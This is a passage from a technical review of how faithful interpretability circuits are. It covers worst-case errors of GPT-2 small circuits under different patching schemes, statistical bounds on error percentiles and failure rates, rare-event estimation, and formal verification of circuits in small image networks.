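For a clean year such as 1705, which leaves 94 valid endings, the same calculation gives ln(98/94), or about 0.04 nats. The error should therefore grow as the clean year gets later, and the researchers found this pattern when they grouped the sample by year.

The mistakes are also mostly harmless if the purpose of the circuit is to explain how GPT-2 small finds a later year. In all ten of the worst mixed pairs, the circuit's most likely ending is the same as the model's. For the dispute that began in 1694, both rank 95 first. The circuit's second and third choices are valid too, except in a few cases where it ranks 50 third.

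The late year can't fully explain the error, though. The matched patches also end in 01, so they create the same contrast between few and many valid endings, yet the largest matched error is only 0.60. In the worst mixed pair, the clean and patch sentences share a century and differ only in the final digits of the year and in the noun, which is a dispute in one and a voyage in the other. The calculation above also gives only 2.98 nats, while the listed error is 5.31. The paper doesn't explain why a different noun should have such a large effect.

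### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the errors in the mixed lists are incompatible with the outputs printed beside them. In one IOI pair, Kevin gives a necklace to Allison. Both the model and the circuit rank Allison first, but the listed error is 13.50 nats. Since the model is nearly certain of Allison, an error that large would mean the circuit gives her name a probability of about one in 730,000. But GPT-2 small chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's top choice must have a probability of at least about one in 50,000, which corresponds to an error of at most about 11 nats.

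A docstring pair has the same problem, with an error of 12.07 even though the model and circuit have the same top answer. In one greater-than pair, the error is 5.13 even though the model's and circuit's logits for their top two endings differ by at most 0.02.

The researchers reran the worst pairs to get these outputs, so something may have differed between the two runs. The paper doesn't mention the mismatch. If the printed outputs are right, some of the mixed errors are too high, and the means might be too. If the errors are right, the outputs don't reliably show what went wrong. The matched lists contain no such contradiction, so there is reason to rely on them more.

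In the matched lists, the worst pair's error is below the stated maximum, at 7.07 rather than 8.83 for IOI and 8.73 rather than 9.97 for docstring. The paper doesn't explain this gap either. The docstring list can't be the ten worst of the million pairs. About 100 of those pairs had an error above 7.33, the 99.99th percentile, but only five of the ten listed pairs do. The researchers may have taken the lists from a smaller sample.

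The text also contains a smaller mistake. It gives the worst matched docstring error as 9.97 standard deviations above the mean, but in the paper's table, 9.97 is the error in nats and the distance is 9.19 standard deviations.

### Is the circuit or the patch to blame?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixed patches for three reasons: the published account of the IOI circuit gives places and objects no role, a model doesn't need to know the place or object to do the task, and the patch inputs still follow the task's template.

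Their patches are also fairly restrained compared with what an adversary could do. All the replacement values in a run come from a single sentence, so they can't be chosen separately for each component. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes what can happen when an adversary can choose separately. Many inactive components contribute a little noise, some positive and some negative, which normally cancels. If the adversary removes only the negative contributions, the rest add up and change the output, even though no single component mattered.

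The objection is that an unsuitable patch, rather than the circuit, may cause the error. This would be a case of the context distortion that Geng and colleagues studied. They selected 50 misrankings under resample ablation, where all the replacement values came from real prompts, and corrected 49 of them by restoring original signals. In 60 of their 100 cases across all ablation methods, they could correct the ranking by restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined, typically 17 connections. They studied rankings, not the largest errors, but their results make it plausible that a few unsuitable signals can cause much of the error.

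KL divergence adds to the problem because it covers the whole vocabulary, so it penalizes the IOI circuit for predicting "them" instead of a name. Wang and colleagues had scored their circuit on the logits of the two names. In one of the worst mixed pairs, Sean gives Tiffany a basketball. The circuit ranks "Tiffany" third, behind "them" and "the", and "Sean" lower, so it gets this prompt right by the original standard.

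So a large mixed error shows that components outside the circuit can strongly affect the model's output on the task, but it doesn't by itself show that the circuit misdescribes how the model chooses a name. The matched failures, in which the circuit outputs the giver's name, are direct evidence against the circuit.

Even the matched patches don't reproduce the tests that the circuits originally passed. According to the survey by Miller and colleagues, the IOI circuit was originally tested by mean-ablating whole attention heads at particular token positions. The docstring circuit was tested by starting from a run on the patch input and restoring the clean values of the circuit's heads. That test is easier to pass, since clean information can leave those heads along connections outside the circuit. Only the greater-than circuit was originally tested by resample-ablating everything outside it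 at every token position, and it has by far the smallest errors here. With three circuits this could be a coincidence, but the other two may do badly partly because this test is stricter than their original ones.

Checking whether an error recurs is one way to tell a bad patch from a bad circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* recommends that an adversary look for ablations that wrongly change the model's output on many inputs, because an ablation that harms one particular input may do so by chance. By this criterion, the "file" error is more than a chance combination, since the same patch causes errors for seven different functions. But it is still one patch out of 1,000. If most other patches leave these functions unharmed, the circuit fails systematically across clean inputs, but only under a small share of patches.

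Averaging the errors in the million pairs over all patches for each clean input, and over all clean inputs for each patch, could settle much of this. If a few patches accounted for most of the tail, the objection to strange patches would be stronger. If a few clean inputs did badly with almost every patch, the circuit would be the more likely cause. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report that in earlier experiments, which used the same patch input throughout, the link between large errors and romantic objects was even clearer. With a fixed patch, errors can differ between prompts only because the clean prompts differ, so the patch alone can't explain the pattern, though it may still interact with some prompts more than others.

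Hadad and colleagues avoid the dependence on sampled patches by proving limits on the error, including limits over whole sets of patch values.

### What the circuits may be missing

Nobody has shown that a dormant "romance" component exists, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso left the search for a mechanism to future work. Zhang and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the object in the sentence matters, since part of the computation missing from the IOI circuit depends on it. However, they studied prompts on which GPT-2 small itself makes mistakes, rather than those with the largest KL divergence.

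A natural next step would be to search for one circuit on prompts with kisses and necklaces and another on the remaining prompts. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* why finding different connections in the two circuits would not be enough to conclude that the model handles romantic sentences differently. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They divided the tokens into four groups by how often each occurs in the training data, added a control condition, and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

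Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly from the same group of tokens. Connections found for only one group also helped when the researchers tested them on the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

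The same test would work for romantic objects. If the additional connections in the "kiss" circuit improved its performance only on romantic prompts, a dormant component would become a much more credible explanation. If they helped equally on prompts about computers and bones, they would more likely be a general omission that matters most on a few prompts. The test can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between two rules, confirmed that six of them used separate groups of components, and detected the difference in all six.

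Many studies keep all of a circuit component's outgoing connections, even if the circuit includes only one of them. Makou and colleagues also found that, in the copying task, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the circuit's own connections. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used the stricter method, so the errors they measured don't necessarily apply to a version of the same circuit that keeps whole attention heads.

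### A later test of the same circuits

Geng and colleagues retested all three circuits in 2026, using 100 prompts per task and three patch prompts for each prompt. The IOI circuit gave the model's answer 99.00% of the time, and the greater-than circuit produced a valid later year 99.67% of the time. Both results are compatible with the matched errors in the 2024 study, since 300 runs will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. The IOI prompts also had the two names in one fixed order, so they covered less of the task.

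The docstring circuit matched the model only 34.00% of the time. Its mean matched error of 1.38 nats had already suggested that its problem is not confined to rare inputs. Its small size may be part of the reason, as Geng and colleagues' version has only 24 connections. Automated searches for circuits of the same size did little better, and the best method averaged 37.19%. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who introduced the circuit in the 2023 post *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, wrote there that it recovers at most half of the model's performance.

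## How many inputs does a tail estimate need?

Every percentile in the last section comes from a sample, and a sample can easily make the tail look better than it is. If a circuit fails badly on one input in 100, a random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such failure. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting a somewhat higher percentile of the sample than the one they want to estimate. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many inputs this takes.

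### A safe estimate of a percentile

Let xₚ be the true p-th percentile of the error, with p written as a fraction. The evaluator draws n independent cases and picks the k-th smallest error, where k is (p + ε)n rounded up. The safety margin ε is small, and p + ε must stay below 1.

The chosen error is too low only if at least k of the n errors lie below xₚ. Each error lies below xₚ with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance that the chosen error is at least xₚ is therefore the chance of at most k − 1 heads:

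Pr(k-th smallest error ≥ xₚ) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n cases. The argument holds for any shape of error distribution, even if the errors have no upper limit, so it works for KL divergence.

In the smallest example, p = 0.95, ε = 0.04 and n = 59. The evaluator picks the largest error, since 0.99 × 59 = 58.41 rounds up to 59. This error is below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 errors are, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. The largest error is therefore at least the true 95th percentile with probability just over 95%. With 58 samples, that probability is just under 95%.

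A sample of 59 inputs gives a loose bound on the 95th percentile, because the largest of 59 errors lies above the 98.8th percentile half the time. For the IOI circuit with matched patches, the 95th percentile was 1.65 nats and the 99th was 2.49, so the bound would often be near 2.5 nats.

A smaller margin gives a tighter bound but takes more samples. In the table, the exact sizes come from the binomial formula, and the last two columns come from simpler inequalities that approximate it.

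| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Exact | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 | 122 | 937 |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | 2,659 | 14,979 |
| 95th | 0.01 | 99% | 2,437 | 4,088 | 23,026 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 | 2,978 | 92,104 |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 | 44,987 | 13,815,511 |

With 1,049 samples, the rule gives the sixth-largest error. About ten errors should lie above the 99th percentile, and the chance of fewer than six is just under 5%. Every sample size from 1,049 up reaches 95% confidence, but because of rounding, only some smaller sizes do. A sample of 999 reaches it because the rule then gives the fifth-largest error, while a sample of 1,000 reaches only 93.4%.

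The Chernoff bound gives a confidence of at least 1 − exp(−nD), where D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p + ε and one that lands heads with probability p. The Hoeffding bound is simpler, at 1 − exp(−2nε²). For the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, the Chernoff bound gives 1.8 times the number of samples needed, and the Hoeffding bound gives 57 times. For the 99.9th percentile, the Hoeffding bound gives 442 times the number needed. Its formula doesn't depend on p, so it must also hold for a fair coin, whose results vary far more than those of a coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000. A computer can calculate the exact sum in a moment, so there is little reason to plan an evaluation with either bound.

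### A million pairs from 2,000 inputs

The theorem needs independent cases, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew a million pairs independently for the matched patches. With a margin of ε = 0.0005, this gives 98.9% confidence for the 95th percentile and near certainty for the 99th and 99.9th. They also claim near certainty for the 99.99th, but p + ε would then be 1.0004, and the rule would need the 1,000,400th-smallest of a million errors, which doesn't exist. A smaller margin of ε = 0.00003 fixes this and still gives more than 99% confidence.

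The mixed pairs are not independent, since each input appears in 1,000 of them. If the error depended only on the clean input, the million pairs would contain 1,000 distinct errors, each repeated 1,000 times, and would be no more informative than 1,000 samples. The same would be true if the error depended only on the patch.

Suppose one patch in 2,000 ruins the circuit's output. A set of 1,000 patches has a 61% chance of missing it, in which case none of the million pairs contains it. If the set includes it once, it appears in 0.1% of the pairs, twice its true share. A million independently drawn pairs would contain it about 500 times.

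Counting the mixed pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider pessimistic, gives 91.9% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01, and 93.4% for the 99th with a margin of 0.005. These figures are exact for 1,000 pairs in which no input occurs twice. The full grid of pairs can be split into 1,000 such sets, but the exact formula holds only within each set and is an approximation for the whole grid. The Chernoff bound holds for the whole grid, because it remains valid after averaging over the sets, but it guarantees only 67.6% confidence for the 95th percentile and 78.7% for the 99th.

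### What a sample without failures shows

Sampling alone can't bound the maximum error, however many samples are taken. Suppose the largest of n sampled errors is 3 nats. If one case in 100n had an error of 1,000 nats, a sample of that size would still miss all such cases 99% of the time. The sample can bound the fraction of cases with errors above 3 nats, but not how large those errors are. That requires more information, such as a known upper limit on the error, a set of cases small enough to run in full, or a proof that covers the cases nobody ran.

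The limit on how many cases can fail is easy to calculate. Suppose the evaluator fixes a threshold in advance and none of n independent errors exceeds it. If the true failure rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, and a single failure in n trials raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. To show that an explanation fails on fewer than one case in a million, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure.

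### Checking while the test runs

These calculations assume that the evaluator chooses n in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, people look at results as they come in, stop when the results seem good enough, or run more tests of the kind that just failed. Every extra look is another chance for a lucky result. Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity to allow for this.

Asiaee estimates the average of a score between 0 and 1 over the declared distributions of inputs and interventions. For a sample size n fixed in advance, the standard 95% interval extends √(ln 40 / (2n)) to either side of the sample average, which is 0.030 after 2,000 runs. Asiaee replaces this interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one for each sample size. With probability at least 95%, all of them contain the true average at once, so the evaluator can stop at any point.

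The simplest way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among infinitely many looks. The look after n runs gets a share of 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 1. After 2,000 runs the interval extends 0.070 to either side, which makes it more than twice as wide as an interval for a single look planned in advance.

A second method, which gives narrower intervals, uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value m of the average. For each m, the gambler starts with one unit of money, and each score B multiplies that money by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a bet the gambler chooses before seeing B. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore rule out any m against which the gambler has reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 units quickly for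 wrong values of m.

Asiaee tried both methods on five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 attention heads. The test copied the clean values of a circuit's heads into a run on the corrupted prompt and computed the clipped recovery score. After 2,000 runs, all five averages were between 0.959 and 0.972, and the betting intervals extended about 0.005 to either side. For the 13-head circuit, betting certified an average of at least 0.90 after 102 runs and at least 0.95 after 357. The simpler sequence took 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 and could not certify 0.95 within 2,000.

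The three-head circuit was also certified at 0.90, after 110 runs, which suggests that the test is lenient. Clean information can leave the restored heads along any connection, as in the original test of the docstring circuit, and clipping gives every overshoot a perfect score.

Since the score can't exceed 1, Markov's inequality gives a weak limit on the tail. The betting interval for the 13-head circuit puts the average recovery at 0.966 or more, so the average shortfall from full recovery is at most 0.034. Therefore, at most 3.4% of cases can have no recovery, and at most 6.8% can recover half or less.

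Asiaee tried to break the guarantee in 500 runs on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In each run, he checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true average in 96.6% of the runs.

### Aiming at suspected failures

An evaluator who has found a few failures may want to test more interventions like the ones that caused them. A plain average would then overstate how common failures are, so Asiaee weights the results. Suppose an intervention makes up 1% of the declared distribution, and the evaluator draws 70% of the tests from that distribution and 30% from a second one in which the intervention makes up half. The intervention then accounts for 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157 of the tests. This is 15.7 times its declared share, so each of its results gets a weight of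 1/15.7.

Drawing some tests from the declared distribution prevents very large weights. In this example no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no single result can dominate the average. The evaluator can change the second distribution after every result, as long as they choose it before seeing the next score. They can't target particular clean inputs in this way, because the proof assumes that inputs always come from the declared distribution.

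Aimed sampling did not save much work in Asiaee's experiments on the digit classifier. Showing that one simplified network agreed with the original less than 70% of the time took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with sampling aimed at parts that had failed before. Certifying that another agreed at least 90% of the time took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively. The difference between 88 and 118 means little, because each median comes from only five runs and the aimed version did better in three of the five matched runs.

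### A certified failure rate

Asiaee always estimates an average, but the average of a suitable score can describe the tail. If the score is 1 when the error exceeds a threshold fixed in advance and 0 otherwise, its average is the failure rate. This score stays between 0 and 1 even when the error has no limit, so all the guarantees apply without clipping. This is an inference from the method. Asiaee scores whether two predictions disagree as 0 or 1, which has the same mathematical form, but he doesn't report a test with an error threshold.

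A certified limit on the failure rate also limits a percentile of the error. For example, if fewer than 1% of errors exceed 3 nats, the 99th percentile is at most 3 nats. Compared with the order-statistic bound, the evaluator can look at results early but has to choose the threshold before the test. An evaluator who tries several thresholds has to divide the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion among them.

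The number of extra inputs needed to allow early looks depends heavily on the method. Asiaee's version of betting keeps λ between −1/2 and 1/2. Against a supposed failure rate of m, each success multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1 + m/2, so reaching 20 units takes about 6/m successes in a row. Zero failures in n trials therefore certify a failure rate of at most about 6/n, twice the 3/n from a single planned look. His results fit this calculation. A copy of the digit classifier with nothing removed, which could never disagree with the original, still needed 64 tests to certify 90% agreement and 125 to certify 95%.

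Certifying that a flawless explanation has a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 6,000 tests with the betting method. The simpler confidence sequence would require about 19 million, because its width doesn't shrink when failures are rare.

### The circuit has to be fixed first

These guarantees apply to one explanation chosen before the test inputs are drawn. If researchers pick the circuit that does best on a sample, its errors on that sample will tend to be too low, so the tail estimate needs fresh inputs.

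The choice of circuit can itself depend heavily on the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for EAP-IG, a discovery method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They resampled each discovery dataset 100 times, drawing inputs with replacement, and reran the search on three tasks and three models. On average, 56% of the connections that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both, which is about the overlap between two 100-connection circuits that share 72 connections. The overlap was 79% with newly generated datasets, so resampling may overstate how much a circuit would change with newly collected data.

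The resampled circuits also disagreed with the model's output on 44% of inputs on average, but Méloux and colleagues did not measure how large the worst errors were. Their results matter for tail estimates because a percentile estimated for one circuit doesn't carry over to the circuit that the same method finds on another dataset.

### Events too rare to sample

When the failure rate is well below 1/n, almost every sample of n inputs contains no failures, so the evaluator can't tell a rate of one in a billion from one in a trillion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate such rates for models rather than explanations. Its definition of the problem covers any yes-or-no property of an output, which includes whether the error exceeds the threshold if the model and the explanation run side by side.

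"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods for estimating how often a small transformer ranks a particular token first on random inputs. The paper found the true rates by running the model on 4.3 billion inputs, then selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that favours the event and weights the results to compensate, much as Asiaee does. It gives the right answer on average, but it has to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search for an input that produces a particular code would fail, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

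The other approach looks at the model's final activations. Wu and Hilton split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combine every first part with every second part. From n activations they get n² artificial ones, and they count how many would produce the token. This resembles the grid of clean and patch inputs, except that clean and patch inputs are independent, while the two parts of an activation may still depend on each other even though they are uncorrelated.

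Importance sampling did better than this recombination, and both did better than plain sampling. But many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator would not have the true rates in practice. They compared the methods again with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination overestimated the rates, especially for those tokens.

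Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten reaches a first level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and moves the copies at random. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more in accuracy across tokens. It also relies on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method scored better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who wants to avoid missing a failure might prefer recombination for the same reason.

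A small sample can also help forecast future risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a test set is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of queries. The same approach could predict a circuit's largest errors on a large set of inputs from its largest errors on a small sample, though this would be a new application.

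Such a forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, and that the test set covers enough of the tail for the fitted curve to hold further out. Both assumptions are hard to defend for a circuit. If a dormant component of the kind that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect in GPT-2 activates on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 inputs will usually include none that activate it, and a curve fitted to the errors on that sample will miss the failures the component causes.

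## Can a circuit's worst error be proved rather than sampled?

A verifier can bound a circuit's largest error over a whole region of inputs, which sampling cannot do. In small image networks, Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits whose error provably stays within a tolerance.

### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in the region. It may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the property), or run out of time.

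Most networks in this research use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In a tiny example, the model is a single unit, M(x) = ReLU(x), the explanation is E(x) = x/2, and x lies between −1 and 1. The simplest method bounds each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and x/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so

−0.5 ≤ ReLU(x) − x/2 ≤ 1.5.

This proves that the error never exceeds 1.5. The bound is loose because it combines ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with x/2 = −0.5, which requires x = −1.

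Splitting the region into two cases gives the exact answer. If x is positive, the unit returns x and the difference is x/2. If x is negative, the unit returns 0 and the difference is −x/2. In both cases the error is at most 0.5. The split therefore proves that the error is within a tolerance of 1, which the interval method cannot do. At a tolerance of 0.4, the split yields the counterexample x = 1, where the error is 0.5.

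The number of cases can double with every unit. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver may have to consider every combination, which for 24 units means almost 17 million. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presented a solver that puts off splitting as long as it can. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how the solver keeps trial values for all the units, even if some violate the network's rules, and repairs the violations one at a time. If it repairs them all, it has a counterexample. This let Katz and colleagues verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

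Newer verifiers also start from tighter bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) − x/2 is at most 0.5. This proves the upper limit without a split. In a deep network, the bounds from such lines are usually looser than the true limits, and the verifier splits units to tighten them. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting.

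### Two networks in one

A verifier analyses one network, but a circuit's error depends on two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and the circuit in what they call a siamese encoding:

1. Copy the network, and in the copy fix everything outside the circuit to its ablation values a.
2. Feed the same input to the original and the copy.
3. Put their outputs side by side. With ten classes, this gives 20 logits.
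4. Ask the verifier whether the two logits for the correct class can differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.

The region Z contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of those of one of a few chosen images. In the notation used so far, a circuit is input-robust if

‖E(z, a) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Joining the networks lets the verifier use the fact that both halves have the same input. Bounding each half separately would make the bound loose, as in the ReLU example.

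For patching robustness, the ablation values vary instead. Let A(Z) be the set of values that the components outside the circuit take when the full network runs on an input in Z. A circuit is patching-robust if, for every image xⱼ on a fixed list,

‖E(xⱼ, a) − M(xⱼ)‖ ≤ δ for every a in A(Z).

The circuit half now runs on xⱼ while the full network runs on a varying input z, and the encoding copies the activations outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit half. All the values in a therefore come from a single input, as in resample ablation.

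### Proving every removal

The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove components one at a time, beginning near the output. In the proved version, it removes a component only if the verifier shows that the circuit without it stays within δ across the region. The version Hadad and colleagues call sampling-based checks only the chosen images themselves.

They ran both on networks for four datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small photographs, and GTSRB German traffic signs. TaxiNet contains runway images, from which the network predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft. Each circuit had to explain three test images, which came from the same class except on TaxiNet. The researchers used zero ablation and searched for at least 100 circuits per dataset. The circuits consisted of neurons on MNIST and of convolutional filters, which detect local patterns,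 on the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Components in the network | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

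All of the proved circuits hold across the region by construction, because the search accepts only proved removals. The more informative result is that they need only 0.7 to 3.3 extra components on average. On MNIST, about four neurons typically appear only in the proved circuit, and about one appears only in the sampled circuit. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the final check ran out of time.

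The low percentages for sampled circuits probably exaggerate how badly these circuits fail. The search keeps removing components as long as the error on three images stays within δ, so it will often stop with the error just below δ. A tiny change to an image can then push the error above δ. The study records whether the error exceeds δ but not by how much, so a circuit that fails at a tolerance of 2 could have a worst error of 2.01 or 20.

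The change can be very small, as in the GTSRB regions, which use ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so no other such file would fit in the region. Most of the sampled circuits still exceed the tolerance somewhere inside it. A thin margin is a more likely reason than a wrong account of how the network recognizes traffic signs.

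The comparison also favours proof because the sampled search never tests a perturbed image. The study doesn't include a search that uses a slightly stricter tolerance, or one that attacks each candidate circuit within the region. Either might close much of the gap with a fraction of the computation.

The result also depends on the metric. Hadad and colleagues repeated the search on MNIST with two other criteria. Across the region, 73.0% of the sampled circuits held when the correct digit had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, but only 6.0% held when all ten logits had to stay within 4 of the model's.

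### Patches from almost the same image

Hadad and colleagues compared the patching robustness of proved circuits with that of circuits found under zero and mean ablation, testing all of them against the whole range of patch values.

| Dataset | Zero-ablation circuits that hold | Mean-ablation circuits that hold | Mean size: zero, mean, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 |
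| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are the least certain, because 31% of the cases timed out and the percentages exclude them. The true figure for zero ablation is between 32% and 63%, depending on how those cases would have turned out. The proved CIFAR-10 circuits also keep 91% of the network's filters, so they simplify it very little.

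In these experiments, a proof of patching robustness addresses only a small part of the worry that a circuit depends on the choice of patch, because the patch values come from images within ε of the one being explained. The components outside the circuit therefore still carry almost all the information they had. If ε were zero, they would keep their original values, and every circuit would pass, even an empty one.

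The circuit sizes fit this explanation. On MNIST, the proved circuits average 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005, compared with 19.9 for the zero-ablation circuits, and grow to 23.2 at ε = 0.05. In a later experiment that combined both kinds of robustness, one search ended with an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. An empty circuit returns the model's output on the neighbouring image, and in that case the output never moved by more than the tolerance.

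Resample ablation with a different sentence or digit is a much harder test. Patching robustness could include this test if the region were chosen around other images, but no such region was used in these experiments.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A circuit's proof holds for three images and small changes to them, at one tolerance, so it doesn't cover a substantially different image of the same digit.

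Enlarging the region soon makes the proved circuits too large to explain much. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased their mean size from 15.8 to 28.8 of 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of 8 filters in the circuit.

Part of the growth on MNIST must come from the verifier rather than the network. The 34 neurons include ten outputs, one per digit. (The paper gives the total as 31 in places, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.) The criterion depends only on the logit for the correct digit, which the other nine outputs can't affect. A perfect verifier would always let the search remove those nine, leaving at most 25 neurons. The circuits averaged 28.8, so the search often kept neurons it could have removed, most likely because the verifier ran out of time.

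The tolerances are also loose. The limit for MNIST and CIFAR-10 is a difference of 2 in a logit, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of 7.4 even if the other logit stays the same. The limit for GTSRB is 5, which allows a factor of 148.

Circuits that must match every logit are larger. The MNIST circuits proved to keep all ten logits within 4 contain 28.1 of the 34 neurons, although all ten outputs do matter in this case.

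### Certifying the choice of examples

Someone who starts from three other images may find a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this instability, which Méloux and colleagues had measured in language models. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs any discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits found, stays out if it is absent from more than a share τ, and otherwise remains undecided.

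The number of edits that the guarantee covers is

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives five edits, because a run deletes all five edited examples with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the edits then make no difference. They can therefore lower the share of runs that select a component by at most 0.41, from above 0.95 to above 0.54.

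So a majority of runs would still select the component. This does not prove the paper's stronger theorem that the component's status stays the same. If every run selects a component unless one particular new example is present, adding that example lowers the share of runs that select it from 100% to 90%. That is below the 95% threshold, so the component becomes undecided after a single edit.

Anani and colleagues report that their method produced image circuits with up to 56% higher accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and GPT-2 circuits with up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. But their guarantee covers only which components are in the circuit, so even a perfectly stable circuit can have a large worst-case error.

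### When does removing parts one by one work?

A good explanation should also be small, and a search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x from three components. For inputs between 0 and 1, its output is x. Setting any one of the components to zero changes the output, so the search keeps all three. But the third component alone would be enough, because the other two cancel.

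Adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, the component x gives the right output alone, but x and ReLU(x) together give 2x. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail.

With a monotonic test, the search ends at a subset-minimal circuit, meaning that removing any component or group of components would make the circuit fail the test. If the final circuit C contained a smaller circuit S that also passes, some component c would be in C but not in S. When the search tried to remove c, the remaining components would still have included all of S. By monotonicity they would have passed the test, and the search would have removed c. But c is in C, so S can't exist.

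Zero ablation isn't monotonic, as the example shows. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined guarantee is, under two conditions. It requires

‖E(z, a) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z and every a in A(Z′),

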